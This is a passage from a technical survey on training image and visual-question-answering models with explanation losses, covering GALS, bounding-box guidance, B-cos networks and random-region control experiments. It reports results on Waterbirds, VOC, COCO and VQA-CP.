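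Petryk and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on a validation set in which half of each class has a mismatched background. A real project might not have such a set. They didn't use background labels, but a setting that strengthened the shortcut would still have scored badly. They tuned on Waterbirds-95 and reused the settings for Waterbirds-100.

### Changing the task by changing the prompt

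The training labels in Waterbirds-100 fit the background as well as they fit the bird. Petryk and colleagues used this to reverse the experiment and train a model to classify the background instead of the bird. They kept the training set as it was, changed the validation and test labels to "land" and "water", and wrote the prompts "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". This time they took the highest value at each pixel across the prompts instead of the average.

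Plain training reached 86.75% accuracy on average and 72.90% on the worst group, which suggests that the background is easier to learn than the bird. The scenery prompts raised the average by 2.22 points and the worst group by 7.32 points, to 80.22%.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the location of the penalty matters. On a mismatched image the two tasks have opposite answers, so a network that gets one right gets the other wrong. A single network's average accuracies on the two tasks can add up to at most 150%. The plain-training baselines add up to 156.6%, presumably because the validation labels, which differed between the tasks, helped select different networks. With the prompts, the total is 168.7%. A general benefit of smaller gradients wouldn't easily explain gains in two opposite directions. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because λ was 1,000 for scenery and 10,000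 for birds.

### Food and apparent gender

Petryk and colleagues also tried two datasets without a planted shortcut. One, Food-101, is a collection of food photographs whose creators deliberately left wrong labels and odd colours in the training images but cleaned the test images more thoroughly. Some accompaniments are also more common with certain dishes; for example, sauce appears more often with baby back ribs than with steak. The Red Meat task uses five of the Food-101 classes, with 500 training images each. With the prompts "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat", GALS reached 71.2%, compared with 69.4% for ABN and 67.4% for plain training.

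The second dataset contains photographs of people, labelled "man", "woman" or "person" according to the words annotators used in captions. The labels therefore record how people appeared to the annotators rather than their gender identity. The training set has 10,565 men and 4,802 women, and the test set has 500 of each. In the training set, men and women tend to appear in different surroundings. The prompts mentioned only "a person".

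| Result on the test set | Plain training | Class weighting | GALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "woman" | 66.8% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Women labelled "man" | 28.6% | 28.6% | 22.6% |
| Men labelled "man" | 83.6% | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Men labelled "woman" | 6.2% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| Gap between predicted and true sex ratio | 0.349 | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Outcome divergence | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

Outcome divergence measures how differently the classifier treats the two groups, and is zero if it treats them alike. GALS improved on class weighting by more than 40% on both fairness measures. It labelled more women correctly than class weighting did, and almost as many men. It did better than plain training on women but worse on men, so accuracy averaged over the two groups rose only from 75.2% to 77.0%.

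### Where the trained networks point

Petryk and colleagues tested whether the classifiers had learned to use the bird by applying the pointing game to maps from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the class score changes. RISE is a better choice here than input gradients because the loss acts directly on those gradients.

| Method | Pointing game, Waterbirds-95 | Pointing game, Waterbirds-100 |
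|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| Class weighting | 59.4% | 26.3% |
| ABN | 51.7% | 26.0% |
| GALS | 69.4% | 59.3% |

GALS scored highest on both sets. On the photographs of people, GALS scored 62.6% and ABN, whose attention is unguided, scored 62.7%, so the guidance made no difference.

ABN's results on Waterbirds-100 limit how much we can conclude from these scores. Its worst-group accuracy was seven points higher than with plain training, but the highest point of its maps fell on the bird far less often. Either ABN's networks used the bird in a way that the highest point doesn't capture, or the two scores measure different things.

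### Two maps that have to be right

With hand-drawn masks, the method depends on one explanation, the classifier's input gradient. GALS adds a second, CLIP's heat map. The gradient has to be faithful, because the penalty is meant to change what the classifier relies on. CLIP's map has to be plausible, meaning that it must highlight the object. If CLIP matched the word "bird" to an image partly because of the water, a faithful map would highlight the water, and GALS would train the classifier to use it.

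Petryk and colleagues show several cases in which CLIP's map fails to highlight the right object. In some Waterbirds images it doesn't single out the bird, and the trained classifier then has trouble locating it too. In one photograph from the gender dataset, the map misses the person, and the GALS classifier attends to much the same places as the plain one. Food images can also be difficult because plates are often cluttered, with the meat off to one side. The researchers give examples of these failures but don't report how often they occur. They expect more trouble with prompts that combine several conditions, such as a person in a blue shirt next to a table. They also warn that CLIP may carry over stereotypes from its training data.

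Even a heat map that highlights the bird is coarse, so a cell at the bird's edge also covers some of the water behind it.

They also tried two versions of CLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. For the classifier's side of the comparison, they tried input gradients, Grad-CAM and ABN's attention map. The table gives validation accuracy on Waterbirds-95, averaged over the two classes.

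| Classifier's explanation | Map from CLIP's ResNet-50 | Map from CLIP's transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 87.26% | 88.25% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.44% | 87.20% |
| ABN attention map | 86.10% | 86.93% |

The transformer's maps gave better averages than the ResNet's with all three explanations. Petryk and colleagues nevertheless chose the ResNet with input gradients, saying that it had the most consistent results on minority classes and fairness. It had the highest accuracy on waterbirds (85.34%) and the smallest gap in the sex ratio, but its outcome divergence on the validation images was the second worst of the six variants. None of the six used blank or scrambled maps, so the ablation doesn't show how much the content of the map contributes. The reversed task comes closer to testing that.

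### When the bias and the object share pixels

The derivation of GALS assumes that every pixel is either relevant to the task or not. A photo of a bird on a lake roughly fits this assumption. Petryk and colleagues mention a task that doesn't, which is estimating a person's age when race is the confounding factor. Both are visible in the same face, so no map can highlight one without the other.

Digits whose colour predicts the class pose the same problem, and the 2017 loss did no better on them than plain training. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) partly solved it in *Learning to Look*. They also obtained maps from a vision-language model, with the prompt "digit", but reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline. They then trained a small network to match its attribution map to that band. With the colours reversed, its accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 0.1% for plain training.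 The pixels in the band are still coloured, so the map doesn't separate colour from shape, but it steers the network towards where shape is easiest to read.

Another approach is to show the network which differences to ignore. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, made pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same bird on land and on water, and trained the network to use the same evidence for both. The feature doesn't need to have a specific location in the image. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for GALS. But somebody has to know the bias to make the pairs, and the pairs include the mismatched birds that Waterbirds-100 leaves out of training. On portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 74.7%. It did less well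 there partly because the image generator could not change a person's apparent gender without changing other things too.

Surner and colleagues also report a 13.8-point lead over GALS on the reversed task, but they compare their 86.7% with 72.9%, the plain-training baseline from 2022. GALS scored 80.2%, so the actual lead is 6.5 points.

### Later attempts to reproduce the gains

Two later works give worst-group results on the birds for both GALS and plain training. One is *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). The other is *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (2026), a Brown University honours thesis by Yang, who is also the first author of *Learning to Look*. Yang tuned each version of GALS separately with 50 trials, then trained it with five random seeds.

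| Experiment | Waterbirds-95, plain | Waterbirds-95, GALS | Waterbirds-100, plain | Waterbirds-100, GALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petryk and colleagues | 73.1% | 76.5% | 34.3% | 56.7% |
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* | 64.9% | 75.4% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| Yang, maps from CLIP's ResNet-50 | 71.2% | 69.2% | 40.3% | 38.1% |
| Yang, maps from CLIP's transformer | 71.2% | 76.0% | 40.3% | 57.2% |

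GALS's scores on Waterbirds-100 are fairly consistent, at 55–57% in three of the four rows. Its gain over plain training varies more, because the plain-training baseline differs by up to twelve points between experiments. In the 2025 comparison, GALS gained only 8.6 points on Waterbirds-100 but was still within two points of Group DRO, which uses background labels but has no mismatched birds to learn from in that dataset. On Waterbirds-95, which does have such birds, Group DRO reached 87.2% and GALS 75.4%. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that guidance by hand-drawn bounding boxes gave 56.1% on Waterbirds-100, about the same as GALS achieved with a sentence.

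The third row uses the configuration that the 2022 paper describes, but this configuration did slightly worse than plain training on both datasets. With the transformer's maps, Yang got almost exactly the 2022 scores. The reason is unclear, but the choice of CLIP encoder evidently matters much more than it appeared to in the 2022 ablation, where the transformer's advantage with input gradients was one point of validation accuracy.

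The Red Meat result did hold with the original configuration. Yang found that accuracy rose from 67.3% with plain training to 71.9% with GALS, and from 48.0% to 57.0% on the worst of the five classes. Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *PARIC*, got 73.3% for GALS on the same task. They also tried to account for CLIP's uncertainty by averaging the maps from 50 slightly different samples of its image and text vectors, but this hardly changed the accuracy (73.5%).

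The fairness result is less secure. On a smaller version of the gender dataset, Nautiyal and colleagues measured an outcome divergence of 0.073 for GALS, with a standard deviation of 0.041 over five runs. Petryk and colleagues had reported 0.022. The subsets differ, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but the standard deviation shows how much the measure can vary from run to run. Nautiyal and colleagues also report accuracies of about 97% for GALS on both versions of Waterbirds, scored by class rather than by combination of class and background. These accuracies are so far above all the other results that the test images probably had mostly matching backgrounds.

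Yang also ran GALS on Decoy MNIST, using the settings from Waterbirds-100. It averaged 73.2% accuracy, compared with 45.9% for plain training, but scored only 26.9% on the worst digit, and results varied widely between seeds. With exact masks, the 2017 loss has averaged above 90% in every published run described so far. The settings may explain some of the difference, but a map from CLIP is clearly a weaker guide than a mask showing exactly where the square is.

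Poor maps are only part of the explanation, however. Yang's thesis proposes a competing method that uses maps from a newer segmentation model and a different explanation loss. To separate the effects of the two changes, Yang tested each set of maps with each loss and tuned every combination separately. On Waterbirds-100, the newer maps with the GALS loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.9%, no real improvement on plain training. The old ResNet maps, which had been useless with a gradient penalty, gave 76.2% with the new loss, a gain of 36 points. Both changes together gave about 85%.

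The new loss acts on a class activation map, which is closely related to Grad-CAM. For class c, it weights the last layer's feature maps Aᵏ by the classifier's own weights w_ck. In a ResNet-50, which averages those feature maps over their Z cells before classifying, the class score is

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\sum_k w_{ck}\,A^k_{uv},$$

where b_c is a constant. The cells of the map therefore add up to the score, whereas an input gradient records only how the score responds to tiny changes. A network can't make its map vanish over the lake simply by becoming insensitive to small changes there. It has other ways to keep the shortcut, since cells over the bird can still carry information from the water, and the loss ignores negative values in the map.

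The timing of the explanation loss also made a large difference. Yang trained on the labels alone for the first 73 of 200 passes, then added the explanation loss, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% on Waterbirds-100. Using both terms from the start, as in GALS, lowered this to 63.4%. Some bad maps did little harm with the new loss. When Yang inverted 15% of the maps, so that they highlighted everything except the bird, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

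On Red Meat, however, the old ResNet maps did better with the original gradient penalty (71.9%) than with the new loss (68.9%). The gradient penalty's weakness on Waterbirds-100 may therefore not extend to tasks where the bias is milder and was not introduced deliberately.

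## Guiding with bounding boxes: everyday photographs and birds

Tracing an object's outline takes a long time, while a map from CLIP takes no human effort but sometimes misses the object. A bounding box, an upright rectangle around the object, is a compromise. It is much quicker to draw than an outline, and because a person draws it, it is usually in the right place. But a box around a bird also contains some of the water or branches behind it, and a loss that treats everything in the box as relevant will encourage the network to use that background too.

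In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues compared ways of training with bounding boxes. Most earlier experiments had used small or artificial datasets, each with its own attribution method and loss, so it was hard to tell which choices mattered. They used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two standard collections of everyday photographs. One photograph can contain several kinds of object, and the network gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each kind. These datasets contain shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, people often appear with bicycles, so a network can learn to treat a person as evidence for a bicycle.

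Rao and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on the new photographs, first with plain training and then with an explanation loss. If a photograph contained several kinds of object, each training step used the map and boxes for one kind picked at random, because computing a map for every class would have taken too long.

### Four losses for the same box

Let A be the attribution map for one class and A⁺ its positive part. The mask M is 1 in every cell inside a box for that class and 0 elsewhere. A hat marks a map divided by its largest value, so that it peaks at 1. For a map with n cells, the four losses are

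$$\begin{aligned}
L_1:&\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_p\big|M_p-\hat A^+_p\big|\\
\text{Per-pixel cross-entropy}:&\quad -\frac{1}{\sum_p M_p}\sum_p M_p\log\hat A^+_p\\
\text{Generalised gradient penalty}:&\quad \sum_p(1-M_p)\,\hat A_p^2\\
\text{Energy}:&\quad -\frac{\sum_p M_pA^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}
\end{aligned}$$

L₁ is the average absolute difference between the map and the box, so it is lowest when the map is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Per-pixel cross-entropy is also lowest when the map fills the box, but it has no term for pixels outside, so a map that covers the whole picture minimises it too. The generalised gradient penalty is the 2017 loss with any attribution map in place of the input gradient. It penalises attribution only outside the box.

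The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. Rao and colleagues took this share from an existing test of attribution maps, a version of the pointing game that uses the whole map instead of only its highest point.

A picture with four cells shows how the losses differ. Suppose that the box covers the left column, but the bird fills only the top left cell and the other three contain water. The mask and three possible maps are

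$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Loss (lower is better) | A₁, mostly on the bird | A₂, fills the box | A₃, fills the box and spills over |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.225 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised gradient penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
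| Energy | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |

L₁ is higher for the map that lies almost entirely on the bird than for the one that spills onto the water outside the box. Energy is equally low for A₁ and A₂, and only the spill onto the water raises it. If P is the total positive attribution inside the box and Q the total outside, the Energy loss is −P/(P + Q). A small increase in the positive attribution of a cell inside the box lowers the loss at the rate Q/(P + Q)². This rate is the same for every cell in the box and is zero when Q is zero.

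The L₁, cross-entropy and Energy losses all discard negative values, which are evidence against a class. A network could therefore keep using land as evidence against "waterbird" without any penalty. The generalised gradient penalty squares the whole map, so it includes negative evidence.

### B-cos networks

Rao and colleagues also varied the type of network, because some networks come with more faithful explanations than others. For any single image, an ordinary network of linear layers and ReLUs (which set negative values to zero) computes a linear function plus a constant:

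$$y(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x).$$

Here W(x) is the input gradient, so multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives that pixel's contribution to the score. This attribution method is called input × gradient. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) explains that these contributions summarise the computation exactly, apart from b(x), but that the resulting map is usually hard for people to interpret.

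B-cos networks, from Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, remove the constant and push the weights to resemble patterns in the image. An ordinary unit outputs the dot product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x.$$

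For B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give an output of 5. With weights of (1, 0), an ordinary unit would output 3, but the B-cos unit multiplies this by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, which is 0.6, and outputs only 1.8. A unit can come close to its maximum only if its weights line up with its input. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, so the weights come to look like parts of the objects.

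For a given input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the unit acts as a linear function. A stack of such layers therefore multiplies out to a single matrix, f(x) = W(x)x. Input i contributes W_ci(x)xᵢ to the score for class c, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. Böhle and colleagues also give each pixel six values instead of three (red, green, blue, and one minus each), partly because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute.

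The contributions must add up to the score, so a decoy's share can't disappear from the map where the gradient is flat, the way it did in the earlier tanh example.

But the map can assign that share to the wrong pixels. The B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) gives its second input a contribution of zero. Yet if that input changes from 4 to 0, the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. An input with zero contribution can therefore change how much another input contributes. In the same way, a lake could affect the score by altering the weights on the bird's pixels, and the map would show only the bird. The explanation breaks down the score exactly, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if the background did.

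Rao and colleagues compared B-cos networks with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an X-DNN, a version of ResNet-50 without bias terms. They explained the ordinary ResNet-50 with input × gradient and the X-DNN with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Integrated gradients normally takes many backward passes, but an X-DNN needs only one.

### Accuracy against localisation

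Rao and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for every combination of network, layer and loss. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. For the attribution maps, they measured the share of positive attribution inside the boxes and the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the thresholded map and the box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. They kept each network unless another did better on every measure.

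The Energy loss put the largest share of attribution inside the boxes on both datasets, and L₁ nearly always gave the best IoU. Both results follow partly from the losses themselves, since Energy optimises that share directly and L₁ favours maps that fill the box. A fairer test used the exact object outlines available for some VOC test images, which neither loss had used. Within the boxes, Energy put a larger share of the attribution on the object itself than L₁ did in every configuration.

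As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns, even a perfect match with the annotation would not make a map faithful.

The type of network mattered most when the researchers applied the loss to maps at the input layer. These are the highest shares that they reached on VOC with Energy:

| Network | Attribution inside boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| X-DNN ResNet-50 | 62.3% | 68.9% |
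| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 69.0% |

The B-cos networks also had the best-localised maps before guidance, so not all of their lead comes from the loss. All three types of network improved at the last layer. Grad-CAM and input × gradient gave similar results there because the two methods are nearly identical at the last layer of a ResNet-50.

Moving attribution into the boxes usually lowered accuracy somewhat, though there were exceptions. For one X-DNN, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points and the F1 score rose by 1.4. Objects appear with the same things in the test photographs as in the training ones, so a person is useful evidence for a bicycle, and a network that stops using that evidence loses information. Tests on VOC and COCO can therefore show how much guidance reduces accuracy, but not whether it protects a network when objects appear with different things.

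### Few boxes and oversized boxes

Guidance needed few boxes. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by only 0.3. IoU improved by up to 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation. Rao and colleagues increased the penalty strength in these runs so that the few annotated images would still influence training.

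To imitate careless annotators, the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50%. Networks trained with Energy hardly changed, while those trained with L₁ got steadily worse. This fits the formulas, because L₁ trains networks to fill the whole box with attribution, including the extra margin.

Computing maps at the input layer is slow because each step has to run back through the whole network. Applying the loss at an intermediate layer made training 1.7 times faster and improved the input-layer maps about as much as applying it at the input layer did.

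### Waterbirds-100 with 48 boxes

To test guidance on an actual shortcut, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, with boxes for a random 1% of the training set, about 48 images. They also reversed the task, as Petryk and colleagues had done with GALS, and trained networks to classify the background with everything outside the box marked as relevant. The guided results are averages over four runs (two random seeds for each of two sets of boxes), and the unguided results are averages over two. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

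| Network and loss | Bird task: landbird on water | Bird task: waterbird on land | Bird task: overall | Background task: landbird on water | Background task: waterbird on land | Background task: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, unguided | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| B-cos, L₁ at input | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| B-cos, Energy at input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
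| Ordinary, unguided | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 46.3 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary, Energy at input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary, L₁ at last layer | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 77.1 |
| Ordinary, Energy at last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 78.9 |

The B-cos network scored 56.1% on waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues call the worst group. It did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, so its worst-group accuracy by the usual definition is 40.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50 with Energy at the last layer is a closer match for GALS, since its weaker group also scored 56.1%. It used 48 boxes and a validation set of only matched birds, whereas GALS used a CLIP map for every training image and chose its settings using mismatched birds.

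As with GALS, comparing the two tasks helps to show whether the location of the guidance matters. On mismatched images, the tasks have opposite answers, and each unguided network's accuracies on the two tasks add up to 100%. A higher total suggests that the boxes steered the networks towards the intended features. With the Energy loss, the B-cos network's totals are 110.6% for landbirds on water and 118.9% for waterbirds on land. The ordinary network's totals are 115.5% and 117.2% when the loss acts on the last layer.

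With the loss at the input layer, however, the ordinary network's totals are 93.1% and 100.3%, so the boxes had no useful effect on which feature it used. Its input-layer maps are very noisy, which Rao and colleagues suspect makes them hard to optimise. B-cos maps are exact and can be steered at that layer, but the best bird classifier was the ordinary network with coarse last-layer maps, which was about seven points more accurate overall. Even so, its accuracy on mismatched birds was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

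B-cos explanations can also help one network learn from another. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), small B-cos networks learned to match both the answers and the explanations of larger ones. They classified Waterbirds-100 birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately than small networks that learned to match only the answers.

B-cos networks originally had to be trained from scratch, which is a serious obstacle for large models. Arya and colleagues instead converted existing networks, including CLIP, by fine-tuning them. This reached the same accuracy as training from scratch 4.7 times faster for a DenseNet-121 and 9.0 times faster for a small vision transformer.

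### Newer networks and boxes from the wrong photograph

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, tested box supervision on CUB, the bird photograph dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds. One of their comparison methods applies the Energy loss directly to a class activation map. They tested a ResNet-50, the transformer Swin-T, and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network.

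| Network | Attribution inside box, plain training | Attribution inside box, Energy | Accuracy, plain training | Accuracy, Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 86.6% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| Swin-T | 36.0% | 41.3% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.4% | 70.6% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

The Energy loss improved the maps of all three networks and hardly changed their accuracy. On the ResNet-50, a cross-entropy loss that favours filling the box gave maps that matched the boxes better, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The choice between concentrating attribution and filling the box therefore seems to have much the same effect as it did in 2023.

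Liang and colleagues also tested whether the boxes need to be correct, a control that the 2023 experiments lack. They added a gate to the ResNet-50, a small layer that gives each cell of the last feature map a weight between 0 and 1, and used an Energy loss to train the gate to concentrate its weights inside the box. This raised the share of Grad-CAM attribution inside the box from 79.0% to 86.2%. When they gave each photograph the box from a different photograph, the share still reached 85.5%. Birds tend to be near the middle of these photographs, so almost any box trains the network to concentrate there. Correct boxes made more difference to a stricter measure of overlap with the box, which rose from 0.588 to 0.667 with them and to 0.608 with the wrong ones.

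On Swin-T, a gate trained with cross-entropy raised the overlap score from 0.280 to 0.896 without a matching change in the underlying features. Grad-CAM uses gradients, and some of these passed through the gate, which added its own shape to the map. When the researchers blocked that path, the score fell to 0.256, although every prediction stayed the same.

Their most worrying result comes from photographs of cats and dogs in which the species was correlated with the background during training. A network trained with cross-entropy on its class activation map put 61.5% of its attribution on the right region. But its accuracy was close to chance on images without a background, and swapping the background changed about 74% of its predictions.

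Faruqui and Dubey (2026) test a similar loss on chest X-rays in *Learning from the Right Regions*. It penalises the share of the strongest Grad-CAM attribution that falls outside a radiologist's box. Like Rao and colleagues, they do not require the map to fill the box, since a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. Across an EfficientNet and three transformers, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. The lowest of the ten penalty strengths produced most of this gain. F1 changed by between −1.4 and +3.7 points, but they trained each setting only once, so differences of this size may be noise.

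In an earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), the same researchers trained 224 networks to compare versions of the loss. Grad-CAM maps were more stable when computed from the raw class score than from the probability, perhaps because the gradient of a probability is close to zero once the network is confident.

ConvNeXt-T does not always improve as much as it did on the birds. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026), training with exact masks of manufacturing defects improved a ResNet-50's localisation score by 18.7% but had no consistent effect on ConvNeXt-T. The proposed reason is that ConvNeXt-T's internal activations carry little information about position, which would leave little for the loss to correct.

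## Testing whether corrected explanations cause the gains: visual questions and medical scans

When accuracy rises after training with an explanation loss, the corrected explanations may not be the cause. The extra loss term also makes the training data harder to fit, which sometimes improves accuracy by itself. One way to separate the two effects is to repeat the training with deliberately wrong regions. If the gain remains, it can't have come from pointing the network at the right regions. The best-known experiments of this kind concern visual question answering, in which a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph.

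### Answering from the question alone

In visual question answering, the spurious feature is often in the wording of the question. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport", so a model can do fairly well on them without using the photograph. The VQA-CP dataset (for "changing priors") exposes this reliance on question wording by rearranging an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

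Most of the experiments use the UpDn model. An object detector typically finds 36 regions in the photograph and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model uses the question to give each region an attention weight, takes the weighted sum of the region vectors, combines it with the question and scores every possible answer. It gets about 63% on VQA v2 but only about 40% on VQA-CP.

### Ranking regions as people do

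Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make UpDn rely on the photograph by training it to rank the regions as people do. (Selvaraju was also the first author of the Grad-CAM paper.) For about 6% of the questions they had maps from an earlier experiment, in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. If E_in is the average value of such a map inside region k, and E_out the average outside it, the human importance of the region is

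$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}.$$

The network's own importance score α_k is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's vector, summed over all its entries. The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It collects the set S of all pairs (r′, r) in which people rank r higher but the network ranks r′ higher, and minimises

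$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S}\big|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\big| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}.$$

Suppose people find a banana more important than the table under it, but the network gives the table an importance score of 0.5 and the banana 0.1. This pair adds 0.4 to the loss, and it stops contributing once the banana scores higher than the table.

Applying the ranking loss to the gradients raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%, while applying it to the attention weights gave 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to how faithfully each measure reflects the regions the model uses. When they hid one region at a time, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. The later layers can ignore a region even when it gets a lot of attention. Agreement between the gradients and the human maps also improved, but only from −0.09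 to 0.18.

Wu and Mooney noticed that the image region supporting the right answer can also support a wrong one, a problem HINT does not address. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the photograph showed a banana. The banana region strongly influenced the score for "banana", as it should, but it also supported "hot dog". Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), therefore also examines how image regions influence the wrong answers.

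SCR starts from a set of candidate regions that should include the important one. Write S(a, v) for the sensitivity of answer a to region v, which is again a summed gradient. The first loss penalises the network if regions outside the set influence the correct answer more than the best candidate does. The second takes that best candidate, v\*, and up to five wrong answers that the network ranks above the correct answer a\*:

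$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*) - S(a^*,v^*)\big).$$

The weight w(a) is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the right one, such as "cow" and "cattle". If the banana region has a sensitivity of 0.5 for "hot dog" and 0.3 for "banana", the loss pushes the sensitivity for "hot dog" down and the sensitivity for "banana" up.

Wu and Mooney used words to choose the candidate objects. They took the nouns from people's explanations of an answer, then picked the detected objects with the most similar names. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.5%, slightly more than human attention maps did (49.2%). Using nouns from only the question and its answer, which needs no extra annotation, gave 48.5%, even though the resulting sets contained only 54–57% of the objects in the human-derived sets. Such a small drop in accuracy could have been a sign that the choice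 of objects didn't matter much.

### The same gains from random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this directly by training HINT and SCR with four kinds of importance scores: human scores, the human scores reversed (one minus each score), random scores, and random scores that changed on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP in per cent, averaged over five runs. UpDn without either method scored 84.0 in training and 40.1 on the test set.

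| Importance scores | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Every version gained eight or nine points, and the regions made a difference of at most 0.2 points. Statistical tests on 5,000 subsets of the test questions found no significant difference between the versions. The versions also got the same questions right and wrong 89–97% of the time.

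Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain is a regularisation effect, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training set so closely. It mainly weakens the link the model learns between questions and their common answers. That link is misleading at test time on VQA-CP, so weakening it helps. On VQA v2, where the link still holds, HINT and SCR with human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement from HINT on VQA v2, but they had trained on all the questions, not just those with human maps.

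The original HINT results fit this account. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose 22 points, from 45.2% (below chance) to 67.3%. It rose 2.9 points on "other" questions, which require naming something, and fell on counting questions. A model that merely stopped repeating the usual yes or no would show much the same pattern.

To check their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues built a method that uses no regions at all. It adds a second cross-entropy term in which the target score for every answer, right or wrong, is zero:

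$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0),\qquad \lambda = 1.$$

P holds the model's scores, A holds the correct ones, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% on the test set, about the same as SCR. The benefit is surprising because, for an answer whose correct score is a, the two terms together are smallest at a/2, so a model that fitted them perfectly would halve every score and leave the order of the answers unchanged. The term probably helps by disturbing the model during training rather than by moving the scores toward the values that minimize it.

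Shrestha and colleagues also argue that if a model truly relied on the photograph, it would improve on both the training and test sets. That seems too strong, since a model that stops using a shortcut also loses accuracy wherever the shortcut works. The results with random regions are much better evidence than the fall in training accuracy.

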